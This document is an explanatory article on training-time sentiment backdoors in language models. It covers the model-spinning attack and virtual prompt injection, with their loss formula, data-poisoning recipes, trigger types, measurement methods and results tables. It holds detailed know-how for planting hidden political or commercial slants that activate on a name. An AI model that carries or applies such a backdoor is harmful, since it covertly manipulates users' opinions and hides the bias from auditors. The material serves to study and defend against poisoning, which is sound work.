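# Training-time backdoors that give a language model's outputs a chosen sentiment, compared with manipulation at inference time

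## What is a sentiment backdoor?

A sentiment backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that makes it write favourably or unfavourably about one subject and normally about everything else. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses the subject and the sentiment. The biased answers still read well enough.

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) gave an early demonstration, using summarisation models and a BBC story about a lion that had escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa. The clean model, trained without tampering, wrote that a three-year-old lion had escaped from the park. The researchers then put a trigger word into the story and gave it to versions of the model that they had tampered with. The one trained to be favourable wrote that a "badass lion" had escaped. The one trained to be unfavourable reported the escape and added that a lion had mauled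 a woman a week earlier. Both summaries fit the story, and an editor who liked drama could have written either. The full text, reproduced in the paper's appendix, mentions a tourist whom a lion had killed the week before at a game park near Johannesburg, and nothing in it rules out "badass".

### How a model picks up a behaviour

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, to improve the predictions. Modern chatbots are trained in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, and each adjustment makes the actual next word a little more probable given the words before it. Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of a request and a suitable response, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them.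 Alpaca, an open model from 2023, was tuned on 52,000 such pairs. Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

All of these stages depend on examples that somebody supplied, so an attacker can poison the data by adding or altering examples to give the trained model a behaviour the attacker wants. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes exposing models to large amounts of untrusted data as common practice, especially in pre-training. The later stages can be poisoned too. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted slants through ordinary request-and-response pairs and through preference training, where they marked the slanted response as better than the model's original one.

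A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines it as one model that has learned two tasks. The backdoored model f* should return the correct output y for an input x without the trigger, and the attacker's preferred output y* for an input x* with the trigger. A sentiment backdoor has no single y*, because a favourable summary of one article is useless as a summary of another. Instead, the output for x* only has to be an acceptable answer that also passes a test the attacker chooses, such as "the summary must be positive". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) call this test the meta-task, and another model has to check whether the output passes it.

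### Triggers

A token trigger is a specific word or string, often one that an ordinary user would not type. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) reproduces an example by Azizi and colleagues, whose backdoored model rated a scathing sentence about a film as negative with 91% confidence. Adding the word "screenplay" to the middle of the sentence changed the rating to positive, with 95% confidence. The attacker has to get the trigger word into the text or wait for someone to use it by chance.

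A semantic trigger is a subject or name that occurs naturally in inputs the attacker never touches. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) describe one such trigger as "discussing Joe Biden". A request to analyse his health care plan activates the backdoor, even if the attacker did not foresee that request. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", and that they use the word backdoor loosely.

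The two kinds of trigger overlap somewhat, since a name is both a string of letters and a subject. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count names as semantic triggers because people write them unprompted. Das and colleagues instead classify triggers by whether they consist of particular tokens or of meaning, and call token triggers "syntactic". Semantic triggers are the useful kind for anyone who wants to sway public opinion, because the people they want to sway supply the trigger themselves.

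Inference time is when someone uses a model after its training has ended. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses this distinction to divide attacks on machine learning into training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. A backdoor is already in the weights when inference begins and is present in every copy of the model, so the attacker has nothing more to do. Manipulation at inference time works through the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model's internal activations without changing the weights, so its effect lasts only while the attacker's text or adjustment is in place.

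### Wrong labels, general bias and plain errors

Much of the older research on backdoors also concerns sentiment, but the sentiment a model detects in text rather than the sentiment it expresses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) backdoored a classifier that only labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". They chose the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time, as the trigger, and trained the classifier to label any review that mentioned him positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91%, the same as the clean model's. Its accuracy on the backdoor task was 98%, compared with 53% for the clean model. Real reviewers had used the name as an insult (one wrote that even Ed Wood could have done a better job), and the backdoored classifier labelled those reviews positive.

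A backdoor in a sentiment classifier makes it mislabel text that someone else wrote, such as a review. Anyone who reads the review can see that the label is wrong, but the error could still do damage, for instance in a system that screens comments or job applications. A sentiment backdoor in a generator slants the text that the model itself writes, so there may be no wrong label for anyone to point to.

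A sentiment backdoor affects the model's answers only when a particular subject comes up, unlike a bias that affects every answer. Yan and colleagues compare their attack with AutoPoison, a poisoning method from the same year whose hidden instruction applies to all inputs. That kind of bias is easier to discover by chance because it shows up in the answer to any question.

Models can also be biased for or against a subject without any attacker. When Yan and colleagues tested Alpaca without a backdoor, 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump were negative, while none of its answers about Joe Biden were. Like the effect of a backdoor, this bias depends on the subject, and it presumably comes from the training text. It might be impossible to tell from the answers alone whether a bias was inherited or planted.

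A slant also differs from a false statement of fact, as the lion summaries show. The clean model wrongly placed the Karoo park in a north-eastern province of South Africa, whereas the human-written summary put it in the Western Cape. The two backdoored models left the province out, so they did not make this error. The unfavourable summary slanted the story by selection, placing a death from elsewhere in it next to the escape.

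A slanted output can still be false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the same models on a story about an election in the Scottish town of Livingston. In the unfavourable summary, local people were disappointed by a lack of progress in mining. In the story, the mines have closed, and the "lack of progress" is a Labour candidate's complaint about the Scottish government. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state that a slanted output must be plausible in context but need not be true.

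### Why a slant is harder to notice than an error

Summaries, translations and answers to open questions have many acceptable versions, and the attacker only needs the model to favour some of them over others. Marking each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on has one correct result, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that nobody can slant such a task without making the result wrong.

Standard quality scores do little to expose this. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how much a summary's words overlap with those of a human-written one. On the lion story, the clean model scored 47.6 for single words, the favourable model 48.5 and the unfavourable model 42.9. An engineer who looked only at that score would have picked the favourable model, though one story is weak evidence.

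A political example from Yan and colleagues is closer to what a user might meet. When asked for an overview of Biden's stance on preventing gun violence, clean Alpaca listed his proposals and called him a strong supporter of the cause. The model with an unfavourable backdoor listed several of the same proposals, but ended by citing unnamed critics who think the measures too weak and Biden too passive. That criticism could appear in a newspaper, and the user has no clean answer to compare it with.

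Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to identify without outside sources when they read responses by hand, but they did not test this with other readers. Their automated scores suggest that the bias is measurable. GPT-4, grading quality out of 10, gave clean Alpaca's answers about Biden an average of 7.3 and the unfavourably backdoored model's answers 5.3. On a general set of requests, the two models scored 5.1 and 5.0. Someone who already suspects the right subject could therefore find signs of the bias, but a general sample of the model's answers would show almost none.

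### Who could plant one

According to NIST, an attacker may control part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters, or the code during training. Three kinds of attacker each control a different combination of these.

An attacker who only contributes data has the least control. In the scenario Yan and colleagues describe, this person slips poisoned examples into the instruction-tuning set, either by publishing a dataset that a developer adopts or by working as a paid annotator. The developer is honest, and the contributor can't control how the model is trained or used afterwards. The poisoned examples must be few and look normal, or someone may remove them.

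Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so many developers download one from a public platform and adapt it to their needs. The supplier therefore controls the weights they start from. The supplier can tamper with the training freely before handing the model over, but cannot see the developer's data or prevent further training, so the slant has to survive that further training. Some attackers have even less access. The Ed Wood attack needed only compromised training code, which generated its own poisoned examples during the victim's training. The attacker never had to see the victim's data or the finished model.

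The attacker can also be the model's own builder, who can poison any share of the training data, up to all of it. Das and colleagues argue that this attacker is realistic for political or ideological slant, because the targets are the users and the builder has no developer to fool. In their scenario, the builder also publishes the model on a sharing platform and so becomes a supplier to whoever downloads it. A builder who runs the model as a service could instead put a hidden instruction in the prompt. Yan and colleagues suggest two reasons one might prefer a backdoor: prompts leak, and an auditor who reviews the logs would find the instruction.

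### How researchers measure a slant

The oldest method of measuring sentiment in a model's outputs uses a sentiment classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov counted the share of outputs that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. This method is easy to run and repeat, but the classifier may capture sentiment only narrowly. Theirs was trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, which may help explain why "badass" counted as praise of a lion. They also used the same classifier to train the slanted models, so some of the measured effect could come from models fitting its quirks.

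Later studies use a language model as the judge. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of each response towards the subject from −5 to +5, counted scores below zero as negative and above zero as positive, and reported the percentages over 200 test requests per subject. Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano score negativity from 0 to 10 and divided the score by ten. The clean model, Llama-2-7b-chat, scores 0.13 on this scale. The two measures can't be converted into each other. A result of 45% on the first means that nearly half the responses were negative, however mildly, while 0.45 on the second is an average strength of negativity. A judge model's ratings may also be biased.

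However sentiment is scored, the score needs a baseline for comparison. If the trigger is a token, the tester can run the same text with and without it. This doesn't work for a semantic trigger, because removing Biden from a question about his health care plan changes the question. Yan and colleagues therefore put identical questions to a clean model, and put similar questions about related subjects to both the clean and the backdoored model. A backdoor against Biden raised the share of negative answers about him from 0% to 44.5%. The slant barely spread to Kamala Harris, for whom the share rose from 0% to 1.5%, or to Trump, for whom it rose from 35.5% to 36%.

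Comparison with a clean model is just as important for interpreting an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the output shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. After Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to favour Biden, 93% of its answers about him were positive. The figure for clean Alpaca was already 82.5%, so the backdoor added about ten percentage points.

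## How can training make a model favourable only when a certain name appears?

Model spinning trains a model to do its task accurately while giving its outputs a chosen slant whenever a trigger appears. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first described the attack in July 2021 in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, which covered only favourable summaries. Their *Spinning Language Models*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, added text generation, translation, other slants and a detection test. In both papers, the attacker controls the training process and the trigger is typically a name.

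### Two obstacles

Ordinary training needs examples of the desired output, so an attacker who wants a summariser to favour a politician would need many varied articles that mention the politician, each with a favourable summary. If partisan writers have covered the subject for years, some suitable text already exists, and training on it will slant the model. No such text exists for a newcomer to politics or a product launched last week. Writing the summaries by hand would take a great deal of work, and a program that wrote them automatically would already be the slanted summariser the attacker is trying to build.

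The alternative is to grade the model's own outputs during training, which requires no slanted examples. A freely available sentiment classifier could rate each summary, and training could adjust the summariser's weights to improve the rating. But a classifier takes words as input, and a model in training produces scores instead. For each position in the summary, it gives every entry in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the main experiments) a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A further procedure picks actual words only when someone uses the finished model.

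Picking the words during training would not help, because the classifier's rating could then not guide changes to the summariser's weights. Training calculates how the error would change if each weight changed very slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. A very slight change in the weights alters the probabilities a little, but it almost never changes which word is most probable. The classifier would receive the same words and return the same rating, so the calculation would give no direction in which to move the weights.

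### Pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got around this by giving the classifier the summariser's word probabilities. A classifier normally looks up each word's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the word, and does its calculations on those numbers. The attack replaces the lookup with a weighted sum. For each position in the summary, it multiplies the embedding of every word in the vocabulary by the probability that the summariser gives to that word, then adds up the results. They call this sum a pseudo-word, and it usually doesn't exactly match the embedding of any real word.

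In symbols, θ(x) stands for the logits that the summariser θ produces for an article x, σ for softmax, and W for the classifier's table of embeddings. The classifier φ then works on

σ(θ(x)) × W

instead of on the embeddings of chosen words.

An invented example with a two-word vocabulary shows why this helps. Suppose the summariser needs an adjective for a lion, and the logits are 0 for "bold" and 1 for "dangerous". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives "bold" a probability of 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27%, and "dangerous" 73%. If the classifier's embedding for each word is a single number, +1 for "bold" and −1 for "dangerous", the pseudo-word is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46.

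Suppose a small change in the weights raises the logit of "bold" from 0 to 0.1. Its probability rises to 29%, and the pseudo-word moves to −0.42. The most likely word is still "dangerous", so a classifier that received only that word would return the same rating as before. With the pseudo-word as input, the rating improves slightly, so training can determine which way to adjust the weights. After many such steps, the logits might be 1 for "bold" and 0.5 for "dangerous". Their probabilities are then 62% and 38%, and the pseudo-word is +0.24.

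After this training, the model can still produce "dangerous", and would do so if the article supported the word strongly enough. The training aims to shift the odds among words that suit the article, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance what a favourable summary of any given article would say.

The attacker passes the classifier's error back through the classifier to the summariser, but changes only the summariser's weights. If the classifier's weights could also change, training could lower the error by making the classifier rate everything as positive.

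The multiplication by W also requires the two models to use the same vocabulary to divide text. BART, the summariser in these experiments, shares its vocabulary with the classifier, which other developers had built on RoBERTa. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov matched the entries as well as they could for models with different vocabularies, but this loses information when the overlap is small. Only 23,283 of the 58,101 entries in their German–English translation model's vocabulary also appear in the classifier's.

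### Four losses

A summariser trained only for a high sentiment rating would soon stop summarising. The attack therefore trains on two versions of each article, one without the trigger and one with it. To make the second version, the attacker finds a name that appears in both the article and its human-written summary, and replaces it with the trigger in both. The altered summary mentions the trigger where a summary naturally would, and is not slanted.

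Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried inserting the trigger at a random place in the article without changing the summary. The model then learned never to include the trigger in its summaries, presumably because none of the summaries it was trained on contained it. A favourable summary that leaves out the politician's name is of little use to the politician. The random method also produced a weaker slant, raising the share of positive summaries by 19.3 percentage points instead of 24.1.

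A loss is a number that grows as an output gets further from what the trainer wants. The slant loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20, and at 60% it is 0.51. The task loss measures in the same way how improbable the model finds the words of the human-written summary. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

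ℓ = α · L_task(x, y) + (1 − α) · L_slant(x*, z) + (1/c) · [α · L_task(x*, ỹ) + (1 − α) · L_slant(x, z̄)]

Here x is an ordinary article and y its summary, x* is the copy with the trigger and ỹ the summary to match, z is the attacker's label and z̄ the opposite label. The number α balances the task against the slant, and the constant c reduces the weight of the two losses in square brackets. Each loss guards against a different failure:

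- L_task(x, y) applies to ordinary articles and keeps the model from forgetting how to summarise.
- L_slant(x*, z) applies to articles with the trigger and creates the slant. Without it the model would treat the trigger like any other name.
- L_task(x*, ỹ) also applies to articles with the trigger, and keeps the model from responding to them with cheerful nonsense.
- L_slant(x, z̄) applies to ordinary articles and pushes their summaries towards the opposite sentiment, so that the model does not become favourable to everything.

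Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the two losses in brackets compensatory. When they removed both, the classifier rated at least 99.5% of the summaries with the trigger as positive, but the text had next to nothing to do with the article. ROUGE-1, the ROUGE score for single words, fell from 41.7 to between 0 and 1.8.

In that test, about 41% of its summaries of ordinary articles were positive, the same as for the clean model. It is therefore unclear, at least on this data, how much the push towards the opposite sentiment was needed. The researchers changed the strength of the two compensatory losses only together, so their results can't resolve this.

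In their first version, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that giving the compensatory losses too much weight made summaries of ordinary articles too negative. Something similar happened in the later experiments with a collection of American patents. The clean model's summaries were 83.6% positive. After the attack, 91.7% were positive with the trigger and only 44.3% without it. Most of the contrast came from making ordinary summaries more negative, which anyone who compared the model with a clean one could have noticed without knowing the trigger.

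Software fills short summaries up to a fixed length with blank padding, which the task loss ignores. A model can therefore also lower the slant loss by putting positive words in the padding, without raising the task loss. To prevent this, the researchers excluded those positions from the classifier's input as well.

### The results of 2021

The main experiments used BART-base, which has 140 million weights, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik". The clean model gave positive summaries for 41.2% of the 11,332 test articles. The backdoored model did so for 40.3% without the trigger and 65.3% with it. ROUGE-1 with the trigger fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. A second model, trained to be unfavourable, raised the share of negative summaries from 58.8% to 73.6%.

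Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered praise the harder slant to produce because news tends to be negative. The gain was nevertheless larger for praise, partly because fewer summaries were positive to begin with. As a share of the summaries that did not already have the intended sentiment, the gain was 41% for the favourable model and 36% for the unfavourable one, so by this measure the attack worked about equally well in both directions.

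The table shows the main results from *Spinning Language Models*. The three middle columns give the share of outputs that the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label. The quality scores are ROUGE-1 for summaries, BLEU (a similar overlap score) for translations, and perplexity (lower is better) for generated text.

| Task and data | Chosen label | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Quality, clean → with trigger |
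|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, BBC (XSum) | positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 41.7 → 40.2 |
| Summaries, BBC (XSum) | negative | 58.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 41.7 → 41.2 |
| Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | positive | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 42.2 → 40.8 |
| Summaries, short dialogues | positive | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 48.0 → 46.5 |
| Summaries, US patents | positive | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 40.1 → 39.9 |
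| Summaries, 38 news publishers | positive | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 38.6 → 35.0 |
| Text generation, GPT-2 | positive | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% | 26.3 → 29.4 |
| Translation, German–English | not stated | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% | 39.4 → 32.1 |
| Translation, Russian–English | not stated | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% | 29.7 → 25.2 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the typical gain at 20–30% and describe the results on the other summary collections as similar to those on XSum. That seems generous, because the gain for favourable summaries exceeded 20 points on only two of the five collections. The attack practically failed on the largest collection, which draws on 38 news publishers. It gained about two and a half points there and lowered ROUGE-1 by more than that.

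The same training works for slants other than sentiment, because the attacker can replace the sentiment classifier with another one. With a model that judges whether a text implies "disaster", the share of summaries judged to imply it rose from 9.3% to 47.6%. With a toxicity detector, the share of toxic summaries rose from 31.3% to 48.9%.

### What did the classifier measure?

Scoring outputs with the classifier used in training can mislead badly. In the experiment without the compensatory losses, outputs with almost no overlap with the reference summaries scored close to 100%. The outputs in the main experiments cannot have been that extreme, because a model that produced nonsense for every article with the trigger could not have kept a ROUGE-1 score of 40.2. It is harder to tell how much of the 24-point gain a reader would recognise as praise. A second classifier trained on different data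 or a panel of readers would have helped, but the researchers used neither and left user studies to future work.

The GPT-2 result is the largest in the table and probably the least impressive. The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 continues a text from its opening, and with the trigger 94.4% of its outputs were positive. In the published sample about the escaped lion, the continuation mentions "fantastic protection measures" and then uses "fantastic" twice more in one sentence. The sample about Livingston uses the word four times, including for food on the Clyde. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed the attack to avoid inserting fixed positive words, but in these samples GPT-2 comes close to doing that with "fantastic".

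Perplexity does not reveal this, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how well it writes. The researchers repeated the experiment with a classifier built on GPT-2 and got an even higher share, 97.1%. This confirmed that their method of matching vocabularies worked, but it was not an independent check on the sentiment, because they had trained the new classifier on the same Yelp reviews and again used it for both training and scoring.

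ROUGE also barely penalises false details. The favourable summary of the Livingston article found "a strong sense of optimism" in the town and placed it on the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. The summary still scored 37.3, five points more than the clean model's. In an example from the first version, a backdoored model wrote that Michelin had agreed to buy a Scottish tyre business for an undisclosed sum. When the same article contained the trigger, the model contradicted this by giving the price as £1.5bn.

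Even by the classifier's standard, more than a third of the XSum summaries with the trigger were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two main reasons. The strength of the slant depends on where the trigger occurs, which the attacker can't control when a journalist writes the article. And some stories are so negative that no summary could be both positive and coherent. In the first version of their paper, they also report that the model sometimes produced a string of positive words unrelated to the article.

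A further weakness is that the trigger was tested on articles about other subjects, with a name in each replaced by the trigger. This allows a clean comparison, because any difference between the versions with and without the trigger must come from the trigger. But replacing somebody's surname with "Bolshevik" doesn't make the article about Bolsheviks. The attack is supposed to work on articles that mention a politician naturally, along with the politician's party, record and opponents, and the main results don't measure that case separately.

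### Real and invented names

The strongest evidence that the attack needs no existing praise comes from names that did not appear in the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a separate summariser for each of 15 triggers. Twelve were common or rare words and word pairs from the BBC articles, and the other three were joke names. The share of positive summaries was 68.0% with "Mark De Man" as the trigger, 69.1% with "Marsha Mellow" and 62.8% with "Sal Manilla". An attacker could therefore prepare a model for a candidate or product the public has not yet heard of.

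Results for the other names varied, and the differences are not explained by how common each name was. "Twitter", "Mercedes" and "Michael" reached about 70%, and so did the much rarer "Mozilla". "Prime Minister" and "United Nations" are common but reached only 51.9% and 50.9%, while the rare "David Attenborough" reached 49.6%. Apart from "Sal Manilla", every trigger reached either about 50% or about 70%.

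The researchers give no reason for this split, but it may be related to summary quality. The triggers near 70% lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.0 to 2.4 points, while those near 50% lowered it by only 0.8 or 0.9. Training may have produced one of two compromises between summarising and praising, for reasons that have little to do with the name itself. Testing this would require repeating the training several times for each name.

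All 15 triggers were names or titles. In the first version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suspected that common nouns would be harder to use because they occur in too many different contexts, but they didn't test this. They also couldn't see why an attacker would want to use one as a trigger.

### Translation

Translation leaves a model less freedom than summarisation, and the attack reduced quality more in translation. For German–English, the share of translations with the chosen sentiment rose by 22.4 points, but the BLEU score fell from 39.4 to 32.1. For Russian–English, the share rose by 13.6 points and the BLEU score fell by 4.5.

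In a sample translation from Russian, the backdoored model describes a lion as "disgraced". The original is about rangers looking for a lion that has escaped from a wildlife park. A summary can call a lion bold or dangerous and still be fair, but nothing in the original supports the adjective that the translator added, so anyone who reads both languages can see the error.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the loss to the short texts, in which changing a single word can alter the meaning. They also had to insert the trigger at random, because their method of replacing a name in both texts doesn't work across two languages. The small overlap between the vocabularies hurt both the translation and the slant. Some of the loss may therefore be due to this set-up rather than to translation itself.

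### Longer training and larger models

Longer training also improved the quality of the summaries but weakened their slant. With the trigger, ROUGE-1 recovered to 41.8, about the same as the clean model, while the share of positive summaries dropped to 49%, compared with 40% without the trigger. An attacker who wants summaries as good as the clean model's would apparently have to accept a weaker slant.

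The largest model Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, BART-large (406 million weights), wrote better summaries than the smaller model but had a weaker slant, although they expected newer and bigger models to give better results. With the trigger, 61.0% of its summaries were positive, a gain of 19.8 points, compared with a gain of 24.6 points for the smaller model. The larger model's slant was also weaker in the first version of the work, where only 51% of its summaries were positive with the trigger.

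Both models are tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly the attack would slant a modern chatbot. Later researchers have planted sentiment backdoors in far larger models by other methods. Das and colleagues tested theirs on models including a Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. *Under the Skin* (2026) includes negative-sentiment backdoors in a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion weights, where the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the type of attack. Size alone evidently does not protect a model, but none of these results come from model spinning.

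### Passing the slant on to other models

An attacker can use a spun model directly, for example to post slanted summaries on social media. In *Adversarial ML Attack that Secretly Gives a Language Model a Point of View* (2022), the security writer Bruce Schneier connected the attack with his existing worry about "persona bots", automated accounts that he expected would chat about gardening or knitting like other group members and only occasionally post something political.

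The attacker can also try to slant a model that somebody else trains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways of doing this, each aimed at producing favourable summaries, with XSum as the victim's data. Again, 41.2% of the clean model's summaries were positive.

If the victim downloads a finished summariser that the attacker has spun and trains it further on clean articles, little of the slant survives. With the trigger present, 44.8% of summaries were positive, a gain of 3.6 points, or about a seventh of the original effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported almost the same figure, 45%, in the first version of their paper, where they took it as a sign that the victim can remove the backdoor by further training. In the later version they count it as a successful transfer. Both descriptions are defensible, because the gain is real but small. With more than 11,000 test articles, 3.6 points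 is too large to be explained by the choice of articles, although the researchers don't report how much the result varies between training runs. It would hardly affect a reader who sees only a handful of summaries.

The attacker can also spin a general-purpose model before anyone has trained it to summarise. In one experiment, the attacker did not know the victim's data and used a different collection of news articles. The model learned to fill in missing words, and the classifier rated only those words. The model quickly degenerated when the classifier rated the whole output. After the victim had trained the model on clean summaries, 47.6% of its summaries with the trigger were positive, a gain of 6.4 points. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points, more than twice the drop in the original attack.

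Poisoning the training data worked best. The attacker has no slanted examples at first, so they use a spun model to summarize articles that contain the trigger and keep the summaries that are both positive and reasonably close to the human-written ones. Of 204,045 attempts, 79,960 passed, and the researchers added them to the original training set. When a clean model was trained on the combined set, 53.7% of its summaries with the trigger were positive, a gain of 12.5 points, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.1 points.

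The victim in this experiment trained in the ordinary way, without using the attacker's model or code. But the poisoned examples made up 28% of the combined training set, far more than a contributor could expect to add without an attentive developer noticing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test smaller amounts.

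## How little poisoned data is enough, and where can it enter?

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's poisoning experiment, slanted summaries made up 28% of the victim's training data. In 2023, Yan and colleagues replaced only 52 of the 52,000 examples used to tune Alpaca, or 0.1%, and the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Their attack, virtual prompt injection (VPI), takes place at training time despite its name. The poisoned model answers as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt.

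### What the attacker contributes

The attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt. The trigger scenario describes the requests that should activate the backdoor, for example "discussing Joe Biden". The virtual prompt is the instruction that the model should seem to have received, for example to describe Biden negatively. If x is a user's request, p the virtual prompt and M the backdoored model, the attacker wants

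M(x) = a response to x followed by p, if x fits the trigger scenario

M(x) = a response to x alone, otherwise.

The poisoned data consists of ordinary requests about the subject, each paired with a slanted answer. For example, a request to analyse Biden's health care plan might be paired with an analysis that dwells on its weaknesses. No example contains p or otherwise states that answers about Biden should be negative, so the model has to learn this from the pairs. The requests vary in task and wording and reliably share only their subject, so training links the hostile tone to the subject instead of to a particular phrase. A new question about Biden then activates the backdoor without anyone adding p to the request. Yan and colleagues tested this with requests worded differently from the poisoned ones, so the models could not succeed just by memorising.

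The choice of requests strongly affects how well the attack works. Like VPI, the AutoPoison attack by Shu and colleagues pairs requests with answers written under a hidden instruction, but it takes the requests at random from the training data. Few of them concern Biden, so an instruction to criticise him hardly changes the training answers. When Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of Alpaca's data by each method, 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative with AutoPoison, compared with 44.5% with VPI.

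*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that Wan and colleagues also showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples were enough to make T5, an older language model, treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

An attacker still needs slanted answers, and getting them was the main obstacle for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Capable chat models removed that obstacle, since anyone can instruct one to give a hostile answer to a neutral question. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions, added an instruction to slant the answer, and had text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, respond. They kept the questions and answers but discarded the instruction. Unlike model spinning, VPI requires no sentiment classifier or control over the training process.

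### Three subjects, two directions

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca and 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data. The table gives the share of 200 answers per subject that had the intended sentiment. The last column gives results for text-davinci-003, which answered the same questions with the slanting instruction in its prompt.

| Subject | Intended sentiment | Clean Alpaca | AutoPoison | VPI | text-davinci-003, openly instructed |
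|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | negative | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | negative | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | negative | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden | positive | 82.5% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI | positive | 82.0% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion | positive | 35.5% | 50.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Yan and colleagues treat the last column as an upper limit, because text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers under the same instruction. VPI came within five percentage points of it in every case except favourable answers about abortion. Putting the instruction openly in clean Alpaca's prompt had much less effect, with negative answers making up 11% of those about Biden, 21% of those about OpenAI and 25.5% of those about abortion. Alpaca followed such an instruction poorly but learned readily from examples, so poisoning's advantage might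 well disappear in newer models that follow instructions better.

Abortion was the hardest subject to slant negatively and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suspect that this is because people have long argued about abortion, so the pre-training text contains a lot about it, while OpenAI is a fairly recent subject on which the model has less to unlearn. Another reason may be that the poisoned data on abortion was less negative. Even when openly instructed to be negative, text-davinci-003 gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time, so perhaps only about a third of the poisoned answers on that subject were negative. Abortion was about as easy to slant favourably as Biden. The gain, as a share of the answers that were not already favourable, was 58% for abortion, 60% for Biden and 83% for OpenAI.

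The unfavourable backdoor lowered the average grade GPT-4 gave to answers about OpenAI from 7.0 to 4.4 out of 10, while the favourable one lowered it only to 6.0. Text-davinci-003's grade fell by a similar amount when it was explicitly told to criticise OpenAI, so the drop seems to come from the slant and not from the poisoning. The unfavourable backdoor also raised the share of negative answers about DeepMind, a rival company, from 6.2% to 11.5%, while the shares for the other eight comparison subjects changed by less than three points.

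### More examples and larger models

Even 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the data, made 26% of the answers about Biden negative. The share rose to 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 260, but adding more, up to 1,040, did not raise it further. Yan and colleagues attribute this ceiling to some test questions that a model can't answer negatively without obviously failing to answer them, such as which president Biden served under as vice-president or what his key achievements are.

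Other behaviours need more poisoned data. The same researchers trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line of code into the Python programs it wrote, and this backdoor began to work only at about 260 poisoned examples. They suspect the pattern was harder to learn because the line could appear anywhere in the program and had nothing to do with the request.

For larger models, the researchers used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the share of negative answers from the clean model and the model trained on 1% poisoned data.

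| Weights | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5% → 33.0% | 3.0% → 61.0% | 12.5% → 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 1.5% → 35.5% | 4.5% → 56.5% | 14.0% → 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 1.0% → 39.0% | 5.0% → 65.5% | 11.5% → 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 0.5% → 40.5% | 5.5% → 72.5% | 15.5% → 28.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable unless the effect has already reached its ceiling. Their figures mostly support this, but the training method mattered at least as much as size. The 7-billion-weight model gave 16% negative answers about abortion when trained with LoRA and 32% when all its weights were trained. With all weights trained, the slant was about equally strong in the 7-billion and 13-billion models. The attack also worked on a commercial model whose weights the attacker never held. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the backdoor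 against Biden in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave negative answers 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

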